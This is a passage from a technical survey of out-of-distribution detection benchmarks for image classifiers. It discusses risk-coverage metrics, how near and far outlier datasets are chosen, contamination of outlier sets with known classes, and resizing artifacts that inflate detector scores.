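Jaeger and colleagues recommend the AURC for any method meant to catch a classifier's failures, which many OOD papers state as their purpose in their introductions. They used it in a benchmark with six ID datasets, including wildlife photographs and biomedical images. The test inputs included ordinary test images, corrupted images, unseen subtypes of known classes, and new classes. The methods included MSP, the maximum logit, the Mahalanobis score, and several that change the training or average repeated runs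 of the network. The table gives the AURC of two post-hoc scores on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset.

| Test inputs | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unseen subtypes of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
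| New classes from SVHN | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Across the study, MSP or a version of it averaged over repeated runs was best or nearly best on everything except new classes, and no other method beat it across the full range of failures. For the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed the ID images that the classifier got wrong, so that flagging them wouldn't affect a score's result. The AURC in these tests still depends on the number of outliers, because each one counts as an error. The study didn't test energy, KNN or ViM, so it doesn't show how those scores would have done.

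Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make MSP perform worse. When a network is very confident, 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of its top probabilities to exactly 1, so MSP cannot rank those images against each other. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised MSP's AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9% at separating correct from wrong predictions. Some published comparisons may therefore have used a weaker baseline than necessary.

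### Corrections to the AURC

Two years later, Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger, showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) that the AURC gives too much weight to errors with very high scores. The system accepts these errors when it has accepted few other inputs, so they have a large effect on the error rate. In a test with 10,000 inputs, an error at the top of the ranking adds 14 times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle.

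Traub and colleagues instead divide the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, including the rejected ones. Averaging this over all levels of coverage gives the AUGRC, in which an error at the top counts only twice as much as one in the middle. It is the average share of inputs that the system both accepts and labels wrongly, and it has a simple formula:

AUGRC = (1 − *F*) × *a* × (1 − *a*) + ½ × (1 − *a*)².

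Here *a* is the classifier's accuracy on the test inputs, and *F* is the probability that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random wrong one. Post-hoc scores computed from the same network on the same inputs share *a*, so the AUGRC ranks them in the same order as *F*.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues, and the correction changed the top three on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, one method had higher accuracy than another and ranked its errors better, but a few confident errors made its AURC worse. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabeled in the dataset.

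Neither metric usually distinguishes minor errors from serious ones. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines risk more generally as an average loss, which could give some errors more weight, but notes that researchers typically count every error equally. *UtilityBench* (2026), which evaluates language models, proves that the AURC can rank two systems in the opposite order from a metric that accounts for the harm errors cause.

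### MSP in the human-centric evaluation

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested more of the popular post-hoc scores in a similar way in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*. In their evaluation, a detector should accept an input if the classifier's label matches the human one and reject it otherwise. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% or 99% of the training images that the classifier labels correctly, then count both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. OpenOOD's full-spectrum tests also include blurred or stylised images of known classes, but treat them as ID even when the classifier mislabels them.

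Zhu and colleagues applied nine scores to 45 classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. Four of their eight test sets contained new classes, and the other four contained ordinary, corrupted or stylised images of known classes. No score consistently beat MSP by a significant margin. On VGG19, an older image network, MSP had the lowest average error at the 99% threshold (31.8%, against 33.7% for ReAct and 68.3% for ViM), while ReAct did slightly better than MSP at the 95% threshold (21.2% against 21.8%). On Swin-B, a transformer, ViM was best at the 99% threshold but beat MSP by only 0.14 points.

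Like accuracy, these averages depend on the mix of test inputs. A separate comparison that keeps the usual FPR95 and the same outliers shows the effect of misclassified images more clearly. On a ResNet-50, GradNorm's FPR95 was 27.5 points lower than MSP's when all ImageNet validation images counted as ID, but MSP's was 16.6 points lower when only correctly classified images counted. Many misclassified images have a low MSP, so leaving them out raises the MSP threshold and fewer outliers pass it.

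### Why keep separate tests for new classes?

The results of Jaeger and Zhu strongly support including misclassified inputs when the goal is to avoid wrong labels. But new classes are also worth testing separately, because a system may need to respond to them differently, for instance by adding a class instead of asking for a second opinion on a difficult image.

Misclassified inputs and new classes also call for different scores. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, set out the ideal score for each task. To minimise errors among accepted inputs, a system should reject those on which the classifier has the highest expected loss. To detect outliers, it should flag inputs with a high likelihood ratio,

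*p*(*x* | OOD) / *p*(*x* | ID),

which compares how probable an input is among outliers and among ID inputs. This ratio doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy.

Experiments show a similar division. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) used the AURC and AUGRC to compare scores on several kinds of network. Simple scores based on softmax probabilities were best at detecting misclassified inputs, while other kinds of score were generally best at detecting inputs from new classes. A single combined result would hide this difference.

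Controlling the error rate on known classes also gives no protection against unknown ones. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee that at most 5% of accepted labels would be wrong. The method selects the threshold that accepts the most images while keeping an upper confidence limit on the error rate below 5%. With the entropy of the softmax output as the score, the system accepted 84.8% of the test images and mislabelled 2.05% of them. The experiment used one network and one training run. More importantly, the guarantee holds only if future inputs come from the same population as the 1,000 images, and outliers by definition come from a different one.

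### Do the scores answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the scores themselves. Training encourages a classifier to learn only the features that help it tell its own classes apart. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs need not learn how both differ from airplanes, so an airplane may produce the features of a typical cat. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, and logit-based scores measure the classifier's uncertainty about which known label to choose. Li and colleagues argue that neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

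The problem with features appears in a ResNet-18 trained on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. The network reached 95% accuracy, but when dogs were used as outliers, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

In a larger test on ImageNet-1K networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear "oracle" on examples of both ID and outlier features to separate the two. Real detectors don't have examples of the outliers they will face, but even the oracle couldn't fully separate the harder outlier sets, and Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. The Mahalanobis score did worse than the oracle, partly because it also uses features that are irrelevant to the particular outliers. Using the outliers to select the most relevant directions in the feature space improved its AUROC by more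 than 10 points on average, but directions selected for one outlier set made detection worse on others.

Logit-based scores can mistake ID images for outliers and outliers for ID images. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects and could have several correct labels, so the classifier is uncertain about them even though they are ID. The AUROC for separating these photographs from outliers was only about 60%. The classifier was also as confident about outlier images of striped textures as about ID images, so detection was no better than chance.

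Li and colleagues argue that common remedies, such as combining features with logits or training on sample outliers, don't remove the underlying mismatch. They acknowledge that extensive pretraining generally helps, but on a difficult outlier set the oracle still had an error above 5% with the largest network they tested.

Knowing the exact density of ID data wouldn't be enough either. In one of their examples, ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and outliers follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A score equal to the true ID density has an AUROC of 85.5%, because it ranks very low values as likely outliers although nearly all of them are ID. Ranking lower values as more likely to be ID raises the AUROC to 92.1%, but choosing that rule requires knowing which side the outliers are on.

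Defenders of the benchmarks can reply that a score may be useful even if it only indirectly measures whether an input belongs to an unknown class. Unusual features and uncertain labels often accompany unknown classes, and a benchmark measures how well these signs identify particular outliers. Much of the evidence from Li and colleagues consists of AUROC and FPR95 results, so the usual tests can reveal the failures they describe. Their argument is a stronger objection to assuming that a score will work equally well on untested outliers than to the benchmarks themselves.

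The word "irreducible" is also too strong. The oracle is a linear classifier that uses only features from the penultimate layer, and a nonlinear classifier, or one that uses earlier layers, might detect differences that the oracle misses. Li and colleagues describe it as a proxy for the best possible performance. They prefer estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but any such estimate requires assumptions about the outliers, because the ideal score in the analysis by Paplhám and colleagues depends on the outlier distribution.

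Finally, some apparent failures come from mistakes in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) investigated a detector with an AUROC of 32.6% on scanned documents and found that the supposed outliers belonged to a class used in training. Retraining without that class raised the AUROC to 91.1%. However, the gap that Li and colleagues describe remained in 19 correctly constructed tests. A linear classifier trained with examples of the outliers reached AUROCs between 87% and 100%, and no detector without such examples matched it.

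## How are near and far outlier datasets chosen?

The difficulty of a detection test depends heavily on which outliers it uses. Researchers call outliers near-OOD if they are hard to distinguish from in-distribution (ID) data and far-OOD if they are easy to distinguish. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, photographs of wolves are near outliers and handwritten digits are far ones.

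"Near" and "far" are usually labels for whole datasets. Researchers assign them based on what the images show, where the images come from, or how badly existing detectors do on them. Different criteria sometimes give the same dataset different labels.

### Similar content and a shared source

An outlier dataset can differ from the ID data in what it depicts (semantic shift) and in how the images look (covariate shift), for instance because of a different camera or drawing style. In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues define near sets as those with only a semantic shift and far sets as those that also have an obvious covariate shift. Far sets should be easier to detect because a detector can use either difference.

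Zhang and colleagues use these groups in version 1.5:

| ID dataset | Near | Far | Basis for the grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | Image content |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | Image content |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Detector performance |

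For CIFAR-10, the near sets show individual objects such as apples and bottles. The far sets show digits (MNIST and SVHN), surface patterns (Textures) and scenes (Places365).

CIFAR-100 is an especially strict near set for CIFAR-10 because both come from the same collection, Tiny Images. Tiny ImageNet comes from a different collection, so its shift from CIFAR-10 is less purely semantic.

The source of an outlier dataset matters because every dataset has quirks from how people collected and selected its images. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, warn that detectors may be improving on benchmarks with separate outlier datasets partly by recognising these quirks. They argue that a useful detector should ignore a change of camera or image compression and respond only to changes that matter for the task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a system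 that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should still recognise the bed.

Similar content doesn't guarantee difficulty, though. The table gives the average AUROC that Zhang and colleagues report for three scores on a ResNet-18.

| | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | CIFAR-100: near | CIFAR-100: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 80.9% | 79.8% |
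| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

The "far" sets are not easier than the near ones for every score. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, MSP and energy do worse on the far group than on the near group, while ViM does much better on it.

### Holding out classes

Another way to make near outliers is to withhold some classes of a dataset from training. The known and unknown classes then come from the same source, so they mostly share the quirks that distinguish one dataset from another.

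Ahmed and Courville recommend withholding each class in turn. For CIFAR-10, they trained a classifier on nine classes, used the tenth as the outlier class, and repeated this for all ten. Rotating the classes is less likely to favour one method by chance than using a single fixed split. They measured average precision with outliers as the positive class, which is an estimate of AUPR-Out. MSP averaged 34.9%, compared with 10% for random scores.

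Some harder tests use closely related ImageNet classes, because a real system may have to notice a new species or an unfamiliar disease. One test has six kinds of spider and withholds one kind at a time from training. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an average precision of 21.2% on this test, only slightly above the random level of 16.7%. On a similar test with six kinds of fungus and the same random level, it reached 42.6%.

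Class splits are also the standard test in open-set recognition, which has essentially the same goal as OOD detection. In a common split, the model trains on six CIFAR-10 classes and the other four are used as outliers. Yang and colleagues consider the evaluation protocol the only difference between the two fields.

The main drawback of splitting one dataset into in-distribution and outlier classes is that each split needs its own classifier, so researchers can't use a standard downloaded network. Zhang and colleagues add that splitting leaves fewer classes on both sides, which makes the test less like real applications. Testing a full CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100 avoids both problems, and the images in both datasets still come from the same source.

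### Grouping by difficulty

ImageNet-1K has 1,000 diverse classes, and it's often unclear whether a new kind of object is semantically near them. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the outlier datasets by how well detectors performed on them. The near group consists of SSB-hard, which covers 980 classes from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and the hand-picked NINCO.

This makes one of their findings partly circular. They report that near-OOD detection remains harder than far-OOD detection, but on ImageNet-1K the near sets were classed as near because detectors did badly on them. The results can still show whether the grouping holds for individual detectors. All 19 post-hoc methods with ImageNet-1K results on a ResNet-50 did better on the far group. On the 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, with the same outlier datasets, RankFeat did worse on the far group, with an AUROC below 50% compared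 with 56.9% on the near group.

The circularity is harmless if "near" only means "hard for the detectors tried so far", but it is misleading if someone explains a low AUROC by saying that the outliers are near, or assumes that "near" means the same for ImageNet-1K as for CIFAR-10. The labels can also change. For ImageNet-1K, the first version of OpenOOD listed only Textures, MNIST and SVHN as far. In version 1.5, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O are also labelled far.

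Choosing outliers that a particular detector gets wrong causes a more serious bias. ImageNet-O, for example, contains images chosen because they were hard for a ResNet-50 with MSP to detect. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 classifiers on it in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, and the ResNet-50 did worst. The first version of OpenOOD included ImageNet-O, but Zhang and colleagues dropped it and criticise another benchmark for using it.

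A confusion score is less circular because it doesn't involve the detection scores under test. It uses a separate classifier, trained on the classes of both the ID and outlier datasets, and measures how much probability this classifier assigns to ID classes when given an outlier. A high value means the datasets are near. The score requires labelled outliers, and its value depends on the extra classifier.

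### Severity levels for each classifier

Galil and colleagues accept that difficulty depends on the detector and give each combination of classifier and score its own test. Their outliers come from ImageNet-21K, after they removed classes that overlap with ImageNet-1K. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take 200 images from each outlier class, and set aside 150 for measuring difficulty and 50 for testing.
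2. Compute the average score of the 150 images. A high average means that the classifier is confident about this class, so the class should be hard to detect.
3. Sort the classes by this average and form every possible group of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
4. Pick 11 groups at equal steps from the easiest to the hardest. These are severity levels 0 to 10, and level 5 has median difficulty.

The AUROC at each level compares the group's test images with the ImageNet validation images. Using separate images for grading and testing prevents a class from looking hard only because a few of its test images happened to be hard.

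With MSP as the score, the AUROC of all 525 classifiers fell as severity rose and was close to chance at level 10. Some classes were hard for nearly all classifiers. Viceroy butterflies look so much like monarchs, an ImageNet-1K class, that every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroy images as monarchs. But most outlier classes appeared at every severity level for at least one classifier, which is evidence against a single list of hard classes.

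Testing at several levels also reveals differences that a single test would miss. Replacing MSP with ODIN raised the AUROC of one vision transformer by 0.4% at level 0 but by 9% at level 10. For some other classifiers, ODIN made detection worse. The best version of CLIP, a network trained on images and text, beat 96% of the other classifiers on average over all levels but was below the median at level 10.

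Galil and colleagues conclude that a few levels are usually enough to choose a classifier, because the levels rank classifiers similarly. This is true of the middle levels, with a rank correlation (1 when two rankings are identical) of 0.98 between levels 3 and 5. But the correlation is only 0.58 between levels 5 and 10, and 0.38 between levels 0 and 10, so a classifier expected to face very hard outliers should be tested on them.

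### Can different tests give a fair comparison?

Zhang and colleagues object that the method is slow, because each new combination requires processing nearly all of ImageNet-21K, and that it gives different detectors different outliers. The easiest group for MSP won't contain the same images as the easiest group for ASH, so it's unclear what a difference between their results means.

Galil and colleagues had already defended such comparisons in an appendix. They argue that a shared test can also be unfair if it is poorly suited to what is being tested. When they compared MSP with other scores, they graded the difficulty of the classes separately for each score, because groups of classes that are hard for MSP might give the other scores an advantage.

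They also offer a proof for level 10. Suppose classifier A does better on its own hardest classes than classifier B does on B's hardest classes. No classes are harder for A than its own hardest, so A should do at least as well on B's hardest classes. A therefore beats B on those classes, where both face the same outliers. A similar argument works for the easiest classes.

The proof has a gap, because the method grades classes by average confidence and not by AUROC, and the classes with the highest average confidence are not always the hardest to detect. Suppose all ID images have a confidence between 0.90 and 0.99. Every image in outlier class P gets 0.85, while half the images in class Q get 0.50 and the other half get 1.00. The method grades P as harder because its average confidence is higher (0.85 against 0.75). But the AUROC is 100% for P and 50% for Q, so Q is harder to detect.

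Even without this gap, the proof wouldn't show that A beats B on A's hardest classes, and it doesn't cover levels 1 to 9. The severity levels are useful for studying how one detector performs as outliers get harder. A shared test is easier to interpret when choosing between two detectors, because both would encounter the same outliers in use.

### Why far outliers overstated progress

Most outlier datasets in the literature belong to OpenOOD's far group, according to Zhang and colleagues. Their ImageNet-1K results on a ResNet-50 show how much this can matter:

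| | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 90.3% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| KNN | 71.1% | 90.2% |

On the far group, all five newer scores clearly beat MSP. On the near group, ASH and ReAct beat it by only one or two points, and the other three do worse. An evaluation using only far outliers would therefore have shown improvements for all five. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress on near-OOD detection has been slower partly because researchers designed and tested methods mainly on far sets.

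This grouping method may exaggerate the contrast, since a dataset on which newer detectors made little progress was more likely to end up in the near group. The CIFAR groups avoid this problem because they are based on content, and the evidence from them is mixed. On CIFAR-100, ViM beats MSP by 3.9 points on the far group but trails it by 5.3 points on the near group. On CIFAR-10, KNN gains slightly more on the near group (2.6 points) than on the far group (2.2 points).

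Some early tests were also easy for reasons unrelated to the objects in the images. Ahmed and Courville point out that low-level image statistics can separate CIFAR-10 from noise, scenes or house numbers, and report that even trivial baselines did reasonably well on the existing benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues exclude the ODIN paper's resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet sets because they contain obvious artifacts.

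ODIN's gain over MSP was far smaller on held-out classes than in its headline result. In Ahmed and Courville's CIFAR-10 test, ODIN's average precision was 36.6%, only 1.7 points above MSP's. The type of outlier may not explain the whole difference, because the two results use different metrics and Ahmed and Courville didn't tune ODIN on the outliers.

### Extreme and synthetic outliers

Recent work adds categories beyond far. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 post-hoc methods on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. They kept OpenOOD's near and far groups and added two more:

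- Extreme outliers differ from ImageNet photographs in both appearance and structure. This category contains MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.
- Synthetic outliers are artificial images that probe specific weaknesses, such as a detector's response to a failing camera sensor. They come from the creators of NINCO, who designed them as unit tests, meaning simple checks that a sound detector should pass.

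Extreme and synthetic outliers are useful because a detector that can recognise an unfamiliar animal as an outlier may still accept the output of a broken camera. They aren't always easy to detect, and results on them varied more between methods and networks than results on near outliers did.

Krumpl and colleagues estimated that the outlier category (near, far, extreme or synthetic) alone accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than the choice of method or network. When they left out the near group, this share fell to 7%. Most of the category effect therefore came from the difference between near outliers and the other three groups, which differed little from one another on average.

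### What a group average hides

Benchmarks often report one average for each group. In this invented example, two detectors face the near group for ImageNet-1K:

| | SSB-hard | NINCO | Average of the two datasets | All outlier images pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 70% | 80% | 75% | 71.1% |
| Detector B | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% |

Detector A has the higher average AUROC, although it is worse on SSB-hard. The average also gives both datasets equal weight, although SSB-hard has more than eight times as many images. If every image counts equally, A's AUROC is

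(49,000 × 70% + 5,879 × 80%) / 54,879 = 71.1%,

and detector B wins. Neither weighting is correct in general, because the sizes of the datasets don't show which outliers a system will meet. The separate results let readers choose their own weights.

An average can also hide a near-total failure on one class. In Ahmed and Courville's CIFAR-10 test, MSP's average precision is 34.9% overall, but it is 49.1% for deer and 14.1% for automobiles. The automobile result is only about four points better than random scores would give.

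## Are the outlier images really outside the known classes?

The standard test counts every image from an outlier dataset as OOD, which is wrong when the image shows one of the classifier's classes. For instance, a landscape photograph may include a seashore, and "seashore" is an ImageNet-1K class. If a detector correctly accepts such an image as in-distribution, the test records an error. The presence of these images in a dataset used as OOD is called contamination.

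### How contamination changes the metrics

Let *c* be the share of supposed outliers that show known classes, and let *p* be the true FPR95, measured on the genuine outliers alone. If the detector accepts contaminated images as often as ordinary ID images, which is 95% of the time, then

measured FPR95 ≈ (1 − *c*)*p* + 0.95*c*.

With *p* = 10% and *c* = 20%, the result is 27%. Out of 1,000 supposed outliers, the detector accepts 80 of the 800 genuine ones and 190 of the 200 that show known classes. A detector that accepted no genuine outliers would still get 19%.

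Contamination affects AUROC in a similar way. An ID image in the outlier set outscores a random ID image half the time, so if such images make up a fraction *c* of the set, the measured AUROC is about (1 − *c*)*A* + 0.5*c*, where *A* is the true AUROC. At 20% contamination, a true AUROC of 97% falls to 87.6%.

Contamination affects FPR95 (OOD positive) most, because its threshold is set to flag 95% of the supposed outliers. If 20% of them actually belong to the known classes, even a perfect detector must flag three quarters of those contaminated images to reach 95%. It then also flags three quarters of the ordinary ID images, so its FPR95 (OOD positive) is 75%.

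These calculations assume that contaminated images score like ordinary test images. A known object in the background may be harder to recognise, so a detector may accept fewer than 95% of contaminated images. If this acceptance rate differs between detectors, contamination can reverse their ranking. Suppose detector A accepts 10% of genuine outliers and 90% of contaminated images, while detector B accepts 15% and 50%. Detector A is correct more often on both kinds of image, but at 20% contamination its measured FPR95 is 26%, against 22% for detector B.

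### The NINCO audit

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, measured contamination in the outlier datasets that researchers pair with ImageNet-1K. They inspected 400 random images from each dataset and counted an image as in-distribution if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. They left unclear images out of the count.

Some contamination is categorical, meaning a whole class in the outlier dataset overlaps with a known one. For example, the Places dataset has a hayfield class, and ImageNet-1K has a hay class. Other contamination is incidental. Pictures in the "striped" class of Textures often show zebras, and some photographs of table knives include a plate. In Places and in Species, a collection of wildlife and fungus photographs, more than half of the inspected images showed known classes.

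Bitterwolf and colleagues then removed the contaminated images and retested a vision transformer. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. Both scores were therefore better than results on the original datasets suggested, and cleaning widened the gap between them.

Contamination also puts stronger networks at a disadvantage. One photograph shows a flying fox with oranges in the background, and "orange" is a known class. The vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence to pass the threshold, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so its detector flagged the image, which counted as correct.

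As a replacement, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 64 classes. They checked each class against dictionary definitions and biological classifications, then inspected every image themselves. They displayed the vision transformer's five most likely classes beside each image to make it easier to keep the 1,000 known classes in mind, and discarded any image in which they saw a known object or couldn't be sure. Seeing the network's guesses may also have made them more likely to overlook known objects that it had missed.

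On NINCO, many newer scores failed to beat MSP consistently across networks. The relative Mahalanobis score was one of the few that beat it fairly reliably. Results also varied widely between classes. The best combination overall, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, often classifying them as sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it classified as bagels.

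### The formula and the cleaned datasets

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested EVA02-L, a large modern image network, on eleven older outlier datasets and on the cleaned samples from the NINCO audit. It reports the lowest FPR95 among 21 post-hoc scores for each dataset. Cleaning lowered this rate from 22.6% to 12.2% on average. The last column of the table gives the FPR95 calculated for the full dataset with the contamination formula, using the cleaned result as *p* and the audit's share as *c*.

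| Outlier dataset | Images showing known classes | FPR95, cleaned sample | FPR95, full dataset | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.3% | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 12.3% | 18.0% | 29.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 9.7% | 21.2% | 31.5% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 7.2% | 11.9% | 30.8% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 35.7% | 48.2% | 54.7% |
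| C-OOD | 38.2% | 9.0% | 13.8% | 41.9% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 24.0% | 33.1% | 53.5% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 7.3% | 30.0% | 54.1% |
| Species | 57.0% | 15.1% | 40.2% | 60.6% |
| Places | 59.5% | 9.2% | 25.3% | 60.3% |

The formula gives values that are too high for every dataset, so in practice it is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. On Species, the measured 40.2% would mean that the detector accepted about 59% of the contaminated images instead of 95%. One likely reason is that known objects in these datasets are harder to recognise than those in ordinary test images. Another is that Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best score separately for each dataset, which on a contaminated dataset favours scores that wrongly flag known objects. The comparison is also rough, because each contamination share was estimated from only 400 images.

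The SSB-hard result matters because Zhang and colleagues still use this dataset as near-OOD in OpenOOD v1.5. Contamination explains only part of its difficulty, since SSB-hard is still the second-hardest of the eleven datasets after cleaning.

### Resizing artifacts

Outlier datasets can also make detectors look better than they are. This happens when the outlier images contain a shortcut, a feature that separates them from ID images but is unrelated to what they show.

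Liang and colleagues created two well-known outlier datasets for the ODIN paper by shrinking Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images to the size of CIFAR images. According to *CSI* (2020), faulty image processing left artificial noise in both. Neighbouring pixels differ more in a noisy image than in a natural one, so the sum of their squared differences can reveal these outliers without a neural network.

*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) shows how much the resizing method matters by comparing results on the same 10,000 LSUN images shrunk in four ways. The table gives the FPR95 of three scores on a ResNet-34 with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. The Gram matrix score checks for unusual correlations between features in several layers of the network.

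| | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 41.5% | 47.8% | 45.5% | 45.3% |
| Energy | 28.6% | 34.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| Gram matrix | 1.8% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 46.3% |

Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one original pixel for each pixel of the small image and ignores the rest, which leaves jagged edges. The other three methods blend neighbouring pixels. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the Gram matrix score looks almost perfect and performs much better than the energy score. With the smoother methods, it accepts nearly half of the outliers and performs worse than the energy score. The scenes are the same in all four cases, so the Gram matrix score must have relied mainly on the resizing artifacts.

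*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports a similar failure. On a version of LSUN with corrected resizing, one model had an AUROC of 51.76%, barely better than chance.

### Relabelling the CIFAR benchmarks

One dataset can have both contamination and shortcuts. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that Tiny ImageNet includes six breeds of dog, although "dog" is a CIFAR-10 class. Yet ODIN had an FPR95 of only 0.46% with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and Tiny ImageNet as the outliers. ODIN must have flagged nearly all of the dogs as outliers, which suggests that it was responding to the source of the images rather than their content.

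Yang and colleagues relabelled the CIFAR benchmarks according to what the images show. They first moved whole classes, such as golden retrievers and Persian cats, to the ID side, and then searched the remaining images for known objects. For CIFAR-10, they moved 1,207 of the 10,000 test images in Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 of the 36,500 in Places365, but only 2 of the 10,000 in LSUN. For CIFAR-100, which has more classes, they moved 2,502 images in Tiny ImageNet, 2,727 in Places365 and 2,429 in LSUN.

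On the relabelled version of Tiny ImageNet, ODIN's FPR95 rose to 55.0%. The energy score went from 1.56% to 50.6%.

A detector that recognised only which dataset an image came from would produce a similar figure. The ID side now has 11,207 images, including the 1,207 moved from Tiny ImageNet, and the threshold can flag 5% of the total, or 560. If every Tiny ImageNet image scores below every CIFAR-10 image, all 560 flagged images are among the 1,207, and the other 647 (54%) pass. A detector that can't tell the moved images, such as dogs, from the rest of Tiny ImageNet would then also accept about 54% of the outliers.

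This probably isn't the whole explanation, because such a detector would still have an AUROC of about 95%, while ODIN's fell from 99.8% to 88.8%. According to *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, the new benchmarks also removed resizing artifacts, and removing them would have made the outliers harder to detect.

Zhang and colleagues follow this relabelling in OpenOOD v1.5 but delete the overlapping images instead of moving them to the ID side. Deletion is enough to remove the contamination, but moving the images makes the test stricter because a detector must also accept images of known classes that come from an unfamiliar source.

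### New classes or new styles?

Even without resizing artifacts, outliers from a different source bring some covariate shift. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to keep it small by taking outliers from ImageNet-21K, which contains ImageNet-1K and went through the same collection process. To avoid contamination, they removed four groups of classes:

- The ImageNet-1K classes themselves, along with all broader and narrower categories. "Frozen dessert" had to go, for instance, because it includes ice cream.
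- All living things, because the category tree is inconsistent about them. It doesn't record that cattle are herbivores, so images of cattle can appear under "herbivore".
- Classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as part of a known general category. A network trained only to tell dogs from vehicles may really have learned to tell animals from vehicles, so it's unclear whether a cat should count as an outlier.
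- Classes that look too much like known ones, such as violas and violins.

The last step took 20 hours of manual selection, followed by a six-hour review for mislabelled images. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images in 637 classes. If one person reviewed every image in those six hours, they spent less than a second on each, so the check was much less thorough than NINCO's. The dataset also contains no unfamiliar animals or plants, which are among the most natural near outliers for an ImageNet classifier.

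The table gives average AUROCs over 13 convolutional networks, an older family that includes ResNet. In the last column, the ID images come from ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles, such as drawings.

| | OpenImage-O against ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
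| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3, but neither beats MSP on ImageNet-OOD. The maximum logit still leads MSP by 0.7 points there because it gives higher ranks to ImageNet images that the classifier gets wrong. It doesn't rank the outliers any lower than MSP does.

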